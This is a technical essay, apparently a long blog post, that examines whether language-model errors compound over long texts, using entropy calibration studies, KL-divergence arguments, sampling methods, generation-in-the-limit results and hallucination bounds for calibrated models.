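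*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that on some synthetic tasks, transformers that learn from short chains of reasoning can generalize directly to much longer ones. Here the model again retrieves information by content, not by position. On another group of tasks, training the model in stages on its own earlier solutions extends the length of the chains it can handle.

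The most direct remedy is to train on longer sequences, though these are rare and take a lot of compute to process. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) calculates how training length trades off against the number of examples, and finds that lengthening the examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them. This makes the extra compute easier to justify.

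These findings matter for very long tasks, but they do not support the claim that models go wrong a little more with every token. A context becomes over-length at a definite point, T, which developers can move, whereas the errors that LeCun and Razied describe can begin with the first token. When GPT-4 lost track of the board on its 25th move, the moves so far took up at most a few hundred tokens, far fewer than such models routinely handle. If a conversation outgrows the context window, software can also drop the oldest tokens, so that the model loses information but its context never becomes over-length.

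### Equal loss, different behaviour

Developers usually measure how good a model is by its log loss on test text kept out of training. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) show in *Position* that two models can have the same test loss and still behave very differently on unusual contexts, so a low test loss doesn't guarantee that a model will cope with them.

Their main experiment uses a toy language whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". Every string obeys two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so no string in the language begins with it. A model can still satisfy the first rule by adding "bb".

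The source never produces "abaa", so whatever the model writes after it has no effect on the log loss. Even infinite test data could not distinguish a model that adds "bb" from one that adds "aaaa".

Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on this language and gave it prompts of eight letters that broke the rule about order. The transformer made the numbers equal in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, whereas an untrained model never did. They then trained two more models, adding a helpful signal for one and a harmful signal for the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their success on the rule-breaking prompts differed widely. The researchers attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, the tendencies that a model's design and training method give it beyond what the data require.

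Few prompts have a probability of exactly zero in real text, but very rare ones have almost the same effect. Suppose a kind of context occurs at one in a billion positions in human text, and the correct next token there is certain. A model that gives this token a probability of only 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 nats each time. This adds about 7 billionths of a nat per token to the average loss, which is more than 20 million times smaller than the lower estimate of Chinchilla's excess loss.

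Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start with a synthetic source of text known to have this ability. If the prompts are long enough, they can construct a second distribution that lacks the ability but is arbitrarily close to the source in KL divergence. The second distribution changes only the answers to a few prompts. These prompts become rarer as they get longer, so changing their answers adds less to the KL divergence.

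How far we can trust test loss therefore depends on which kind of "out of distribution" is meant. The test text is itself new, so a low loss on it is direct evidence that the model handles new human text well on average. A test on sequences no longer than T provides no evidence about contexts longer than T, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* notes that scaling laws for loss fail to predict length generalisation. Test loss is measured on human-written contexts, so it applies to contexts the model wrote itself only as far as the two are alike.

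The result is a reason not to be confident that a model will succeed or that it will fail on improbable contexts. Razied argued that if a model has seen no examples of correct output for some region of inputs, we should not expect correct predictions there. The toy transformer is a small counterexample, because none of its training strings broke the rule about order, yet it still applied the rule about numbers almost half the time when that rule was broken. But another model with the same loss can do much worse. To find out whether a model recovers after writing that the queen was captured, researchers have to give it that context and see what it writes next.

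## The argument that generated text drifts away from human text

Razied argues in the comments on *Contra LeCun* that generated text becomes improbable under the distribution of human text. His short derivation treats human text and model text as two Markov chains, random processes in which the next token depends only on a limited number of earlier ones. Entropies and divergences below are averages per token.

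It starts with the probability of a typical human text, which follows from a theorem called the asymptotic equipartition property:

p(human text) ≈ exp(−n × H(p))

Razied then works out how probable the model's text is under p. Since log p(x) equals log q(x) minus log [q(x)/p(x)], we can average the two parts separately over text that the model generates. The first part averages −n × H(q) and the log-ratio averages n × D(q||p), so

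p(model text) ≈ exp(−n × [D(q||p) + H(q)])

Dividing this by the probability of human text gives

p(model text) / p(human text) ≈ exp(−n × τ), where τ = D(q||p) + H(q) − H(p)

Finally, Razied argues that τ is always positive. If τ were 0.1 nats, a typical 1,000-token text from the model would be about 3 × 10^43 times less probable under p than a typical human text of the same length.

The algebra is correct up to the last step. But as the post's author pointed out, exponential factors like this one appear in almost any comparison of long sequences, because small differences per token multiply. A huge factor therefore doesn't mean that any particular sentence is strange.

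### Why τ can be negative

D(q||p) is never negative, so τ could only be negative if H(q) were smaller than H(p). Razied ruled this out by describing H(p) as the uncertainty that remains for a perfect model with an unlimited context window. Extra context cannot raise uncertainty on average, so a real model, which has less context, should be more uncertain.

This is true of a model that gives each token the exact probability it has in human text after the previous five tokens, but ignores everything earlier. Its entropy is the uncertainty of human text given only those five tokens, which is at least H(p). But a model can also differ from human text by being too confident. For example, it might give "queen" a probability of 0.99 where human commentators write it 90% of the time, which makes its entropy too low.

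A biased coin and two imperfect models of it are enough to show the problem. The coin is the source p. It lands heads 90% of the time, so its entropy is 0.325 nats per toss.

| Model's chance of heads | Entropy of the model | Divergence of the model from the source | τ | Typical run of 100 tosses from the model, under p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.044 | +0.22 | 3 × 10^9 times less probable than a typical real run |
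| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.071 | −0.20 | 4 × 10^8 times more probable than a typical real run |

The first model is too random and behaves as Razied predicted. The second is too predictable, and its output becomes exponentially more probable under p as it gets longer.

That output is still not typical of the real coin. Replacing one tail with a head makes a sequence nine times more probable, so a sequence with 99 heads is about 400 million (9^9) times more probable than one with 90. However, only 100 sequences have exactly 99 heads, while about 17 trillion have 90. The real coin lands heads 99 or more times in only about one in 3,100 runs of 100 tosses. Razied's derivation measures only whether the model's text is too improbable, so it misses text that is too probable to be typical.

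### What is true of any imperfect model

We can repair the argument by comparing the probabilities that q and p assign to the same text, instead of the probabilities that p assigns to two different texts. The average of log [q(x)/p(x)] over the model's own samples is n × D(q||p). The entropies no longer appear, so this average cannot be negative, whether the model is too random or too predictable.

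The ratio q(x)/p(x) gives the odds that the model produced a text x, as assessed by a judge who knows both distributions exactly and at first considers either source equally likely. For a typical run of 100 tosses from the coin with a 0.8 chance of heads, the odds are about 85 to 1 that the run came from that coin. For the coin with a 0.99 chance, they are about 1,250 to 1. The judge can identify the second coin in fewer tosses, although its output is more probable under p.

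More generally, the judge can tell apart any two different sources that are stationary and ergodic, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. Stationary means that the statistics stay the same over time, and ergodic means that one long enough sample reveals all of them. Some short pattern occurs more often in one source than in the other, and the judge can identify the source by counting that pattern, because its frequency approaches its true value as the sample gets longer.

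A model with a finite context window that gives every token a nonzero probability meets these conditions in the long run, since it can eventually get from any context to any other. Human text fits them less well, because a cookbook does not eventually turn into a legal judgment. It may be better to treat p as a mixture of many authors. Suppose a model perfectly imitated one author who produced a millionth of all human text. Then q(x) could never exceed a million times p(x), so the log-ratio would stay below 13.8 nats at any length, and the judge could never be certain that a machine wrote the text. The judge would still eventually detect a model whose errors were unlike any human author's.

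Chinchilla's estimated excess loss of 0.16 to 0.23 nats per token gives a rough idea of how soon the judge could identify generated text. If D(q||p) were also that large, the judge would typically reach odds of 100 to 1 after 20 to 29 tokens, and 1,000,000 to 1 after 60 to 86. A real reader would need much more text, since nobody knows p.

The estimate also uses the wrong divergence, since excess loss measures D(p||q) and the judge uses D(q||p). For the coin with a 0.99 chance of heads, the excess loss is 0.144 nats, twice the divergence that the judge uses. For the other coin, it is 0.037 nats, slightly less than the judge's divergence. The difference could be much greater for language models, as with the model that occasionally wrote "moon" in its chess commentary.

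### Accumulating evidence and actual drift

None of this shows that generated text drifts, meaning that later passages are less like human text than earlier ones. The coin with a 0.8 chance of heads differs from the real one by the same amount at toss 1,000 as at toss 1. The judge becomes more certain only because it has seen more tosses, each of which adds the same evidence on average.

The chain rule splits n × D(q||p) into a sum with one term for each position in the text. Each term is the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the source's, averaged over contexts the model has written. The total grows in proportion to n if the terms stay constant, and faster if they rise with position, which is when the text is actually drifting.

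Researchers cannot measure these terms directly, because p is unknown. But they can easily measure a model's entropy on its own text, because the model supplies the probabilities. A model is "entropy calibrated" if this entropy equals its log loss on human text. If the entropy starts near the log loss and then climbs as the model generates more text, the model's own output is putting it in contexts where it is more uncertain than it is on human text.

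### Entropy in early models

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found such a rise in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, a log loss of about 3.2 nats per token, and a perplexity of 61.2 on long texts it had generated, an entropy of about 4.1 nats per token. Three other models, two of them older recurrent designs, showed smaller gaps of 0.2 to 0.5 nats.

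They also asked how large the gap could be in theory. If a model has excess loss ε per token, texts are T tokens long and there are M tokens on the list, then

|L − H(q)| ≤ √(2ε(T+1)) × (log M + log(1/ε)/T)

Strictly, this result applies to a slightly altered model that writes completely random text with probability ε, so no text has zero probability. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) summarises the result as showing that entropy at step t can deviate from log loss by as much as ε + √(εt).

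The bound allows a large gap but does not predict one. Entropy can never exceed log M, about 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so the bound is uninformative once 2ε(T+1) reaches 1. At an excess loss of 0.16 nats, this happens by the third token.

Braverman and colleagues show with an example that no better bound is possible without further assumptions. Their hypothetical model writes exactly like the source, except that at each step it has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to random words. For T = 1,000, the switch adds only about 0.001 nats per token to the loss on human text, yet about 37% of the tokens in the model's own 1,000-token texts are random. If the source has an entropy of 1.7 nats per token, the model's text averages about 5. A model with a tiny excess loss can therefore still break down severely, as long as it never recovers.

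### Whether larger models drift less

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on 19 base models from four families, with 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters. For 5,000 examples from each of three datasets, they gave each model the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a Reddit story or a solution to a programming contest problem, along with the writing prompt or problem statement if there was one. The model then wrote up to 1,024 more tokens. They compared its entropy at each step with its log loss at the same position in the human version.

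Log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly with position. Entropy rose above it, and the gap widened as the text got longer. This is evidence of actual drift, at least over the first thousand tokens in base models sampled at temperature 1.

Larger models were hardly better on prose. The researchers fitted a power law in which the average gap is proportional to model size raised to an exponent. An exponent of zero means size makes no difference, and a more negative exponent means the gap shrinks faster as models get larger.

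| Text | Exponent predicted by theory | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Contest code | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

In the newer families, a model ten times larger has a gap about 26% smaller on prose and 55% smaller on code. The researchers suspect that the newer families improve faster with size because their developers used cleaner and less varied data at the end of training. They couldn't check this because only Pythia's training details are public.

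The predictions come from a toy model that learns only how often each token occurs. Once it generates a token that appeared exactly once in training, the rest of its text is more random. The chance of this at each step is proportional to m^(1/α−1), where m is the number of training tokens and α describes how quickly frequencies fall from common tokens to rare ones. In prose α is about 1, so the chance barely falls with more data, because a larger training set keeps adding new rare words. In the contest code α is 1.5, and the chance falls faster.

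The match is suggestive, but it rests on three datasets, and Cao and colleagues themselves call for more. The prediction also concerns scaling with training data, while the measured exponents describe scaling with model size. These are equivalent only if developers increase both together, and Pythia's developers trained every model size on the same data. Finally, the toy model can never recover from an error, whereas real models might make errors as often as the theory suggests and still recover.

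### What entropy reveals about τ

Log loss equals H(p) + D(p||q). Substituting this into the definition of τ gives

τ = D(q||p) + D(p||q) + [H(q) − L]

Neither divergence can be negative, so if a model's entropy is above its log loss, τ must be positive and at least as large as the gap. For GPT-2, the gap was about 0.95 nats per token in long texts. Razied was therefore right about the sign of τ for GPT-2 and for the base models that Cao and colleagues tested.

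Razied's explanation does not account for these measurements, however. A model with a five-token memory that exactly matched human text over that span would be as uncertain on its own text as on human text, because every six-token sequence would be equally common in both. Its entropy would equal its log loss at any length. The models in these experiments have entropy above their log loss, so something other than a short memory must be involved.

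When entropy is below log loss, τ can have either sign. It is negative only if the gap is larger than the two divergences combined. The coin with a 0.99 chance of heads exaggerates the real coin's bias. It has an entropy of 0.056 nats and a log loss of 0.47, and its τ is −0.20. A coin with a 0.01 chance of heads has the same entropy, which is also far below its log loss, but its τ is +1.96 because it reverses the real coin's bias.

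This leaves the sign of τ open for many of the models people use. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally lowers entropy and raises log loss on human text, and that some of the largest tuned models have entropy below their log loss. In the Llama 3 family, tuning seemed to widen the gap between the two instead, but they suspect their software split the text into tokens incorrectly. They did not test any reasoning models.

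*Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two entropies more directly and reports that text from two groups of models has less entropy per word than a corpus of American English. If so, H(q) is smaller than H(p) for these models, contrary to Razied's assumption, although τ could still be positive. The evidence is weak because the paper describes one of its estimates as "most likely wrong" and links the problem to sample size.

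An average can also hide differences between individual texts. Cao and colleagues print excerpts from Wikipedia articles continued by the base model Qwen2.5-14B. The excerpts with the highest entropy are strings of broken words and symbols. Those with the lowest include a numbered list of tropical storms and an accurate-looking summary of an episode of *The Office*, which are predictable, like the coin that almost always lands heads. A model whose average entropy is too high can therefore still write some texts whose entropy is too low.

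### Truncated sampling and its cost

The usual remedy for excess entropy is truncation, which excludes less probable tokens from sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, such as 0.9, so it keeps more tokens when probability is spread more evenly. Min-p sampling drops every token whose probability is less than a chosen fraction of the most probable token's.

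All three rely on the assumption that improbable tokens are mistakes, which is only partly true. Suppose that after "White took the", human commentators write "bishop" once in 200 times. The model does the same but also writes "moon" once in 100 times, and otherwise splits evenly between "queen" and "pawn". Keeping the top three candidates would keep "moon" and drop "bishop". Keeping the top two removes both, which reduces D(q||p) at this step from infinity to 0.005 nats but makes D(p||q) infinite, because the model can no longer write "bishop".

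Lowering the temperature is a milder form of the same trade-off, because every token remains possible. At a temperature of 0.63, the coin with a 0.8 chance of heads matches the real one. At 0.3, it becomes the coin with a 0.99 chance of heads, and τ turns negative. The sign of τ therefore depends on both the trained model and the sampling settings.

In the tests by Cao and colleagues, temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced the language models' entropy but, unlike in the coin example, raised their log loss. We should expect this because training has already adjusted the next-token probabilities to minimise log loss, so sharpening them all by the same amount raises it. The researchers treat log loss on human text as a measure of diversity, since a model can only keep it low by giving some probability to everything that people write. The temperature at which entropy matched log loss was similar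 for models of different sizes, which fits their finding that larger models drift about as much as smaller ones on prose.

In theory, the trade-off can be avoided. Braverman and colleagues proved that raising the probability of each whole text to a power and rescaling can match a model's entropy to its log loss without increasing the loss. Ordinary temperature does this one token at a time and ignores where each token leads. Rescaling whole texts would make "moon" less likely if confusion tends to follow it, and could leave "bishop" almost unchanged. But this requires summing over every possible text, which no computer can do.

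They therefore also tried looking only one token ahead and lowering the probability of tokens that lead to an uncertain next step. This reduced an older recurrent model's perplexity on long texts it had generated by almost 20 points. Cao and colleagues later proved that a procedure with manageable running time could remove the mismatch without raising log loss, if it had accurate predictions of the entropy after each candidate token. They call the procedure impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate.

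*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) presents a practical version called EPIC. It estimates the entropy of the next few tokens for only the leading candidates, then uses those estimates to adjust the candidates' probabilities. With a lookahead of four tokens, the entropy of the generated text stayed close to the target, while top-k, top-p and min-p all systematically missed it.

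Another language model preferred EPIC's outputs to those of min-p sampling for 58% of stories and 56% of news summaries. It preferred plain top-k sampling to min-p for 54% of stories, so EPIC's advantage over simple truncation is small. On a random subset of school maths problems, the model solved 85% with EPIC and 79% when it always picked its most probable token. These percentages are consistent with a subset of 82 problems, in which case the difference would be five problems.

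## Whether coherent and true text needs a match with the training distribution

The longer an imperfect model writes, the easier its text is to tell apart from human text. Razied drew a stronger conclusion: a model that writes for long enough must generalise very far beyond its training data "to give good outputs". This conclusion also assumes that text has to resemble human text statistically to be coherent and true. *Contra LeCun* rejects that assumption.

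### The near-copy objection

Razied's exponential factor compares the probabilities of whole sequences. The author replied that this factor matters only if the goal is a sequence nearly identical to one the source would produce. A chess commentary would count as nearly identical if a human commentator might have written it, with the usual phrases in the usual proportions, even if it didn't match a real commentary word for word.

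Readers want the text to make sense, which is a weaker requirement than matching the training distribution. The author compared this to imitating one person, where the aim is to produce "a new, different, individual" who does other things and is still human, rather than a perfect clone.

The proposal was therefore to judge a model by how good q is relative to p at each next-token step. Judging steps is reasonable, because a text makes sense if each step continues it sensibly. But comparing each step with p amounts to using the old measure, because the divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at its steps. By that measure, a model that prefers "however" to "but" has imperfect steps, even though no reader would mind.

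### Success as the probability of acceptable text

An exact criterion leaves p out. Take a prompt c and a standard, such as coherence or truth, and let A be the acceptable set, which contains every continuation of c that meets the standard. Then

P(success) = q(A | c) = the sum of q(x | c) over all x in A

If the standard allows no errors along the way, this probability equals the product of the (1−e_t) terms in the compounding-error argument. If only the final result counts, A also includes texts that go wrong and then recover. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) similarly defines a model's error rate as the total probability the model gives to a set of erroneous strings.

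Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that people usually want a correct answer from a language model, rather than a match with the training distribution. To win a gold medal at a mathematical olympiad, a contestant needs only one correct solution per problem, out of an enormous number that differ in approach, wording and punctuation, and would gain nothing by matching the mix of solutions that other people write.

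They also prove that a learner can answer correctly without matching the demonstrators' distribution. Suppose the true standard of correctness is one of a limited list of candidates, and we know nothing about which correct answers the demonstrators prefer. Matching their distribution is then impossible, but the proposed method still learns to answer nearly as well as the demonstrators. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate standards and does not depend on how many answers are correct. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind next-token training, can fail in the same setting.

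Two imaginary models show how far success and closeness to p can come apart. The word-habit model uses one harmless word, say "however", for 2% of its tokens, where the source uses it for 1%. Otherwise it writes exactly like the source. Its divergence per token is

D(q||p) = 0.02 × log(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × log(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039 nats

The false-token model doesn't do this, but once in every 10,000 tokens it inserts a token that makes a statement false, such as "queen" when only a pawn was captured. The source inserts such a token once in every million.

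| | Word-habit model | False-token model |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence D(q\|\|p) per token | 0.0039 nats | 0.00036 nats |
| Divergence after 10,000 tokens | 39 nats | 3.6 nats |
| Excess log loss, D(p\|\|q), per token | 0.0031 nats | 0.00009 nats |
| 10,000-token texts with no false token | 99% | 37% |

After 10,000 tokens, a judge who knew both distributions would typically give odds of about 10^17 to 1 that the word-habit text came from the model, even though the text is no less coherent. The false-token model is less than a tenth as far from the source, but nearly two thirds of its texts contain a false statement that a human author would almost never have made.

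In the third row, the harmless habit adds about 33 times as much excess log loss as the falsehoods do. Next-token training reduces this loss, so a model can get much closer to human text without becoming much more truthful.

Human authors differ from one another in the same way. If one novelist writes "however" once in a hundred words and another writes it twice, the judge can tell their books apart as easily as it detected the word-habit model. Each novelist's text is out of distribution relative to the other's, even though both make sense.

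Closeness would still be enough for success if a model could get close enough. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality,

|q(A) − p(A)| ≤ √(nD/2)

where D is the divergence per token in either direction. To guarantee that a model's success rate on 10,000-token texts is within ten percentage points of the source's, D must be at most 0.000002 nats. The lower estimate of Chinchilla's excess loss, 0.16 nats, is 80,000 times larger. No guarantee of this kind is therefore available for real models, but the lack of a guarantee is not evidence of failure.

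The growing gap between generated and human text therefore matters for the quality of the generated text only if improbable contexts make a model more likely to write something wrong. Razied's answer to the objection addressed this possibility.

### Generalisation by definition

Razied replied that "producing good outputs on inputs with low probability is by definition 'generalisation'". On this view, learning the pattern of human thought from text is a case of generalising far rather than a way to avoid it.

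This is a serious reply, and the acceptable-set criterion does not answer it. The probability that a model gives to acceptable text depends on a function that training fits to contexts people wrote. In a context that people almost never write, the training data hardly constrain the function's output, as Reizinger and colleagues showed with toy transformers.

Correct examples can even fail to convey what makes an answer correct, as Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues show in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026). In one of their examples, each question has three possible answers, numbered 1 to 3, and two of them are correct. There are two possibilities:

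- Answer 1 is correct for every question, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question.
- Answers 2 and 3 are correct for every question, and answer 1 never is.

A teacher demonstrates one correct answer per question but never happens to choose answer 1. The student sees a mixture of 2s and 3s, and no number of these examples can show whether answer 1 is always right or always wrong. If the student answers 1 on new questions, it may be wrong every time, but choosing between 2 and 3 may be a guess. If the student could try answer 1 once and hear whether it was right, the problem would disappear.

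The case from Hanneke and colleagues shows that more data of the same kind does not always fix the problem. They designed it to be hard, and it does not show that human text resembles it.

However, Razied's definition makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. If good output on any improbable input counts as generalisation, then continuing the word-habit text requires generalisation too. That text is 39 nats from the source after 10,000 tokens, yet the extra "howevers" hardly affect what a sensible next sentence would be. A false report of a captured queen lowers the probability of a text by far less but affects every later move. The distance in nats therefore doesn't measure how hard the generalisation is. No entropy calculation can establish the narrower claim Razied needs, which is that models often write deviations that change what should come next and then handle them badly.

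*Contra LeCun* also argues that pure imitation can in principle take a learner arbitrarily far. In its example, an expert's work includes building and running a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, that reproduces the expert's own behaviour. A faithful imitator would build and run the same machine, and so would have all the expert's skill after watching once. More speculatively, *Contra LeCun* suggests that human language might offer a similar shortcut, since people use it to describe their own reasoning.

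Razied called this a good point but added two conditions. The imitator has to become like the machine, rather than leave it running separately. The environment must also be free of large random disturbances, because otherwise the expert makes small adjustments that nobody can learn from a single demonstration, and the (1-e)^n decay applies again. The author replied to the first condition that only the behaviour of the overall system matters, but admitted having no clear way to extend this contrived example to real language.

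Razied eventually conceded that none of his arguments strictly prevents a model from learning the structure of human thought from text. This left him with a prediction about how far neural networks generalise rather than a proof that long text must fail. He would still be "somewhat surprised" if a model learned that structure, because neural networks for vision and robotics did not seem to generalise that far, though he allowed that "maybe text really is special". He also suggested that skills might become stable one after another, so that a model could perhaps learn arithmetic efficiently only once its grammar stayed stable in text of any length.

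### How much context sense requires

Two questions remained for the author. The first was whether people's writings encode their patterns of thought. If they do, the author strongly expected a fairly short context window to be enough to represent those patterns. If they don't, the second question was whether a learner could still infer some form of general intelligence from text without an impossibly long search.

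Patterns are different from facts about the case at hand. The rules of chess are short and stay the same throughout the game, but the position changes with every move and depends on all the moves before it. A model that has learned the rules perfectly still needs the position to tell whether a capture is legal.

Kalai and colleagues give an example of a context that is too short. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it. Suppose the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" are equally likely, and the correct completions are "her mind" and "his mind" respectively. Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must give "her" the same probability in both cases. Whatever that probability is, the model will be wrong half the time, even with more training.

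*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, 2016) gives a general bound on how long a window a predictor needs to do well on average. If knowing the entire past of a sequence would reduce the uncertainty about its entire future by at most I nats, then a predictor that uses only the most recent I/ε tokens falls short of the best possible predictor by at most ε nats per token on average. For a source that switches among a million hidden states, I is at most 13.8 nats, so about 1,400 tokens are enough to come within 0.01 nats per token of the best possible predictor on average.

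This supports the author's expectation, but only on average. The false-token model has an average error of 0.00009 nats. For the same source, the theorem guarantees an error that small only for a window of about 146,000 tokens. A predictor with a much shorter window could predict nearly every token almost perfectly and still fail on the rare token that depends on an early chapter.

One commenter on *Contra LeCun* argued that long documents are less demanding than they look because they tend to become modular as they grow, with each section depending less on what came before. This fits cookbooks and encyclopedias, but it fits detective novels and proofs much less well. The solution in a detective novel's last chapter must agree with an alibi in the second, and any step in a proof may use any earlier lemma or definition.

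Writers can shorten these dependencies by carrying the important facts forward. A complete chess position fits in one line of text, a mathematician can restate a lemma without its proof, and a novelist can keep notes on who was where. If a model does the same, a bounded context window may be enough for a text of any length. The notes have to be correct, though, because everything written afterwards relies on them. They may also leave out a detail that seemed minor but later matters.

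The facts must also be in a form the model can use. Another commenter described part of a chess position to an early version of ChatGPT and asked where the white rook was. The model answered correctly one time out of ten when the description read "3 empty squares on a8 b8 c8, then a white rook R on d8", and six times out of ten when it read "three empty squares, then a white rook R on d8". This was an informal test of a weak model, but both descriptions name the rook's square, so it shows that a fact can be in the context window and still have too little influence on the output.

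It is therefore still unclear whether bounded context is enough for long plots, games and proofs. That depends on how well a model selects, records and rereads the relevant information, and the distance between p and q is a very poor measure of this.

### Valid text without identifying the language

Razied's prior was that we should not expect correct output where there were no examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that an algorithm can produce correct new output from surprisingly little information. In their model, a language is any infinite set of strings, and the algorithm has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string of K eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string it has not yet seen, and it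 gets no feedback on whether its output is correct. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to K.

Mark Gold showed in 1967 that an algorithm in this position generally cannot identify K, even for quite simple families of languages, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that it can always generate from K.

Their simplest example uses whole numbers in place of strings. Each candidate is an arithmetic progression that either starts at some number or extends forever in both directions. Suppose the adversary has revealed 7 and 10. Every progression that contains both also contains 13, 16, 19 and so on, so the algorithm can safely produce those forever, even though it may never determine whether K contains 4 or 8.

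In general, the remaining candidates may have no new strings in common. Using the first candidate on the list that contains every example so far can also fail. If K is the even numbers and "all whole numbers" comes earlier on the list, no example will rule out the earlier candidate, so the algorithm may keep producing odd numbers.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's solution is to prefer smaller languages. They call a candidate critical if it contains all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also contains them. The argument then has three steps:

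1. K eventually becomes critical and stays so, because any earlier candidate that fails to include all of K will at some point conflict with an example.
2. The critical languages are nested, each inside the ones before it on the list.
3. After t examples, the algorithm picks the last critical language among the first t candidates. Once t is large enough, this is either K or a subset of K.

From then on, it is safe to generate from the chosen language, according to *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024). The algorithm cannot detect when it has reached this point.

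This result does not involve probabilities, so producing valid text does not in principle require matching a distribution. It also extends to prompts. If every candidate language has arbitrarily long strings that begin with a given prompt, the algorithm eventually continues such prompts correctly, even if it has never seen an example that begins the same way.

But Kleinberg and Mullainathan also give an example that favours Razied. Suppose two candidate languages both contain every string that begins with "a", but one contains only the odd-length strings that begin with "b" and the other only the even-length ones. An algorithm may see any number of examples beginning with "a" and still be unable to determine how to continue the prompt "b". It succeeds in the limit only because the adversary must eventually reveal a string that begins with "b". A real model has no such guarantee, because no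 training set contains every valid text. Whether it continues an unfamiliar context correctly depends on whether the languages consistent with its training data agree about that context.

The guarantee is stronger when the list of languages is finite and there are no prompts. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) points out that the number of examples needed then depends only on the list, not on which language is the true one or on the order of the examples.

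The algorithm gives up breadth to achieve this validity. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that it may end up using an ever smaller part of K, which the definition allows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether this loss of breadth is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues summarise later work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

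Next-token training pushes a model towards breadth, because log loss penalises it for ruling out anything that people write. This pressure makes factual errors more likely.

### Why calibrated models state falsehoods

Readers can often judge from the text alone whether it is coherent, but not whether it is true. A chess commentary that wrongly reports the queen's capture and never mentions the piece again may still be coherent. Better generalisation can improve coherence, but it cannot supply a fact that does not follow from the training data.

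Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary. Their example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A model that predicts text should assign quite a high probability to sentences like this, because people write them. If it makes one up, the sentence is almost certainly false. By contrast, a model can work out systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, from a rule.

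Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated language model must generate false statements at a certain rate, even if its training data contain no errors and nobody gives it a misleading prompt. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Roughly, a language model is calibrated in their sense if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability are about as common in human text as that probability implies.

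The rate comes from an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is an estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data occur only once. Then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be missing from the training data. A calibrated model gives roughly that much probability to new birthday statements. Each person has 365 possible birthdays and only one is right, so nearly all of the 20% falls on false statements.

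Kalai and colleagues generalise this by comparing writing with a yes-or-no test. They mix valid statements with an equal number of randomly chosen errors and use the model to classify them. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate in classification) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source assign to statements above the threshold.

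Both kinds of classification mistake put probability on errors. If the test accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it. If the test rejects a true statement, the model gives too little probability to something people write. A calibrated model must put the missing probability on other statements below the threshold, and few of those are true.

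Training makes δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability in total, rescaling their probabilities would lower its log loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss has δ near zero. A small δ is a much weaker condition than matching the source, because a model that gave every possible statement the same probability would also have δ = 0.

For arbitrary facts, the bound becomes

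error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question occurs only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million examples, a calibrated model must give a false birthday to at least 18% of questions. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about 20%, so the bound is nearly tight.

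These results support LeCun's view that some errors remain after any amount of next-token training, but not his explanation for them. Kalai and Vempala observe that fitting whole documents and fitting single tokens are the same statistical task because of the chain rule, so the theorem applies regardless of how a model produces its text. Kalai and colleagues add that people also speak one word at a time. Both papers allow that limited computation or a particular design may cause further errors.

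The bound applies to single statements, so it doesn't grow with the length of the text. Length matters only because longer texts can contain more of these statements. If a biography includes 20 arbitrary facts, and each is independently false with probability 20%, only about 1% of such biographies are entirely true. But a long proof may contain no arbitrary facts.

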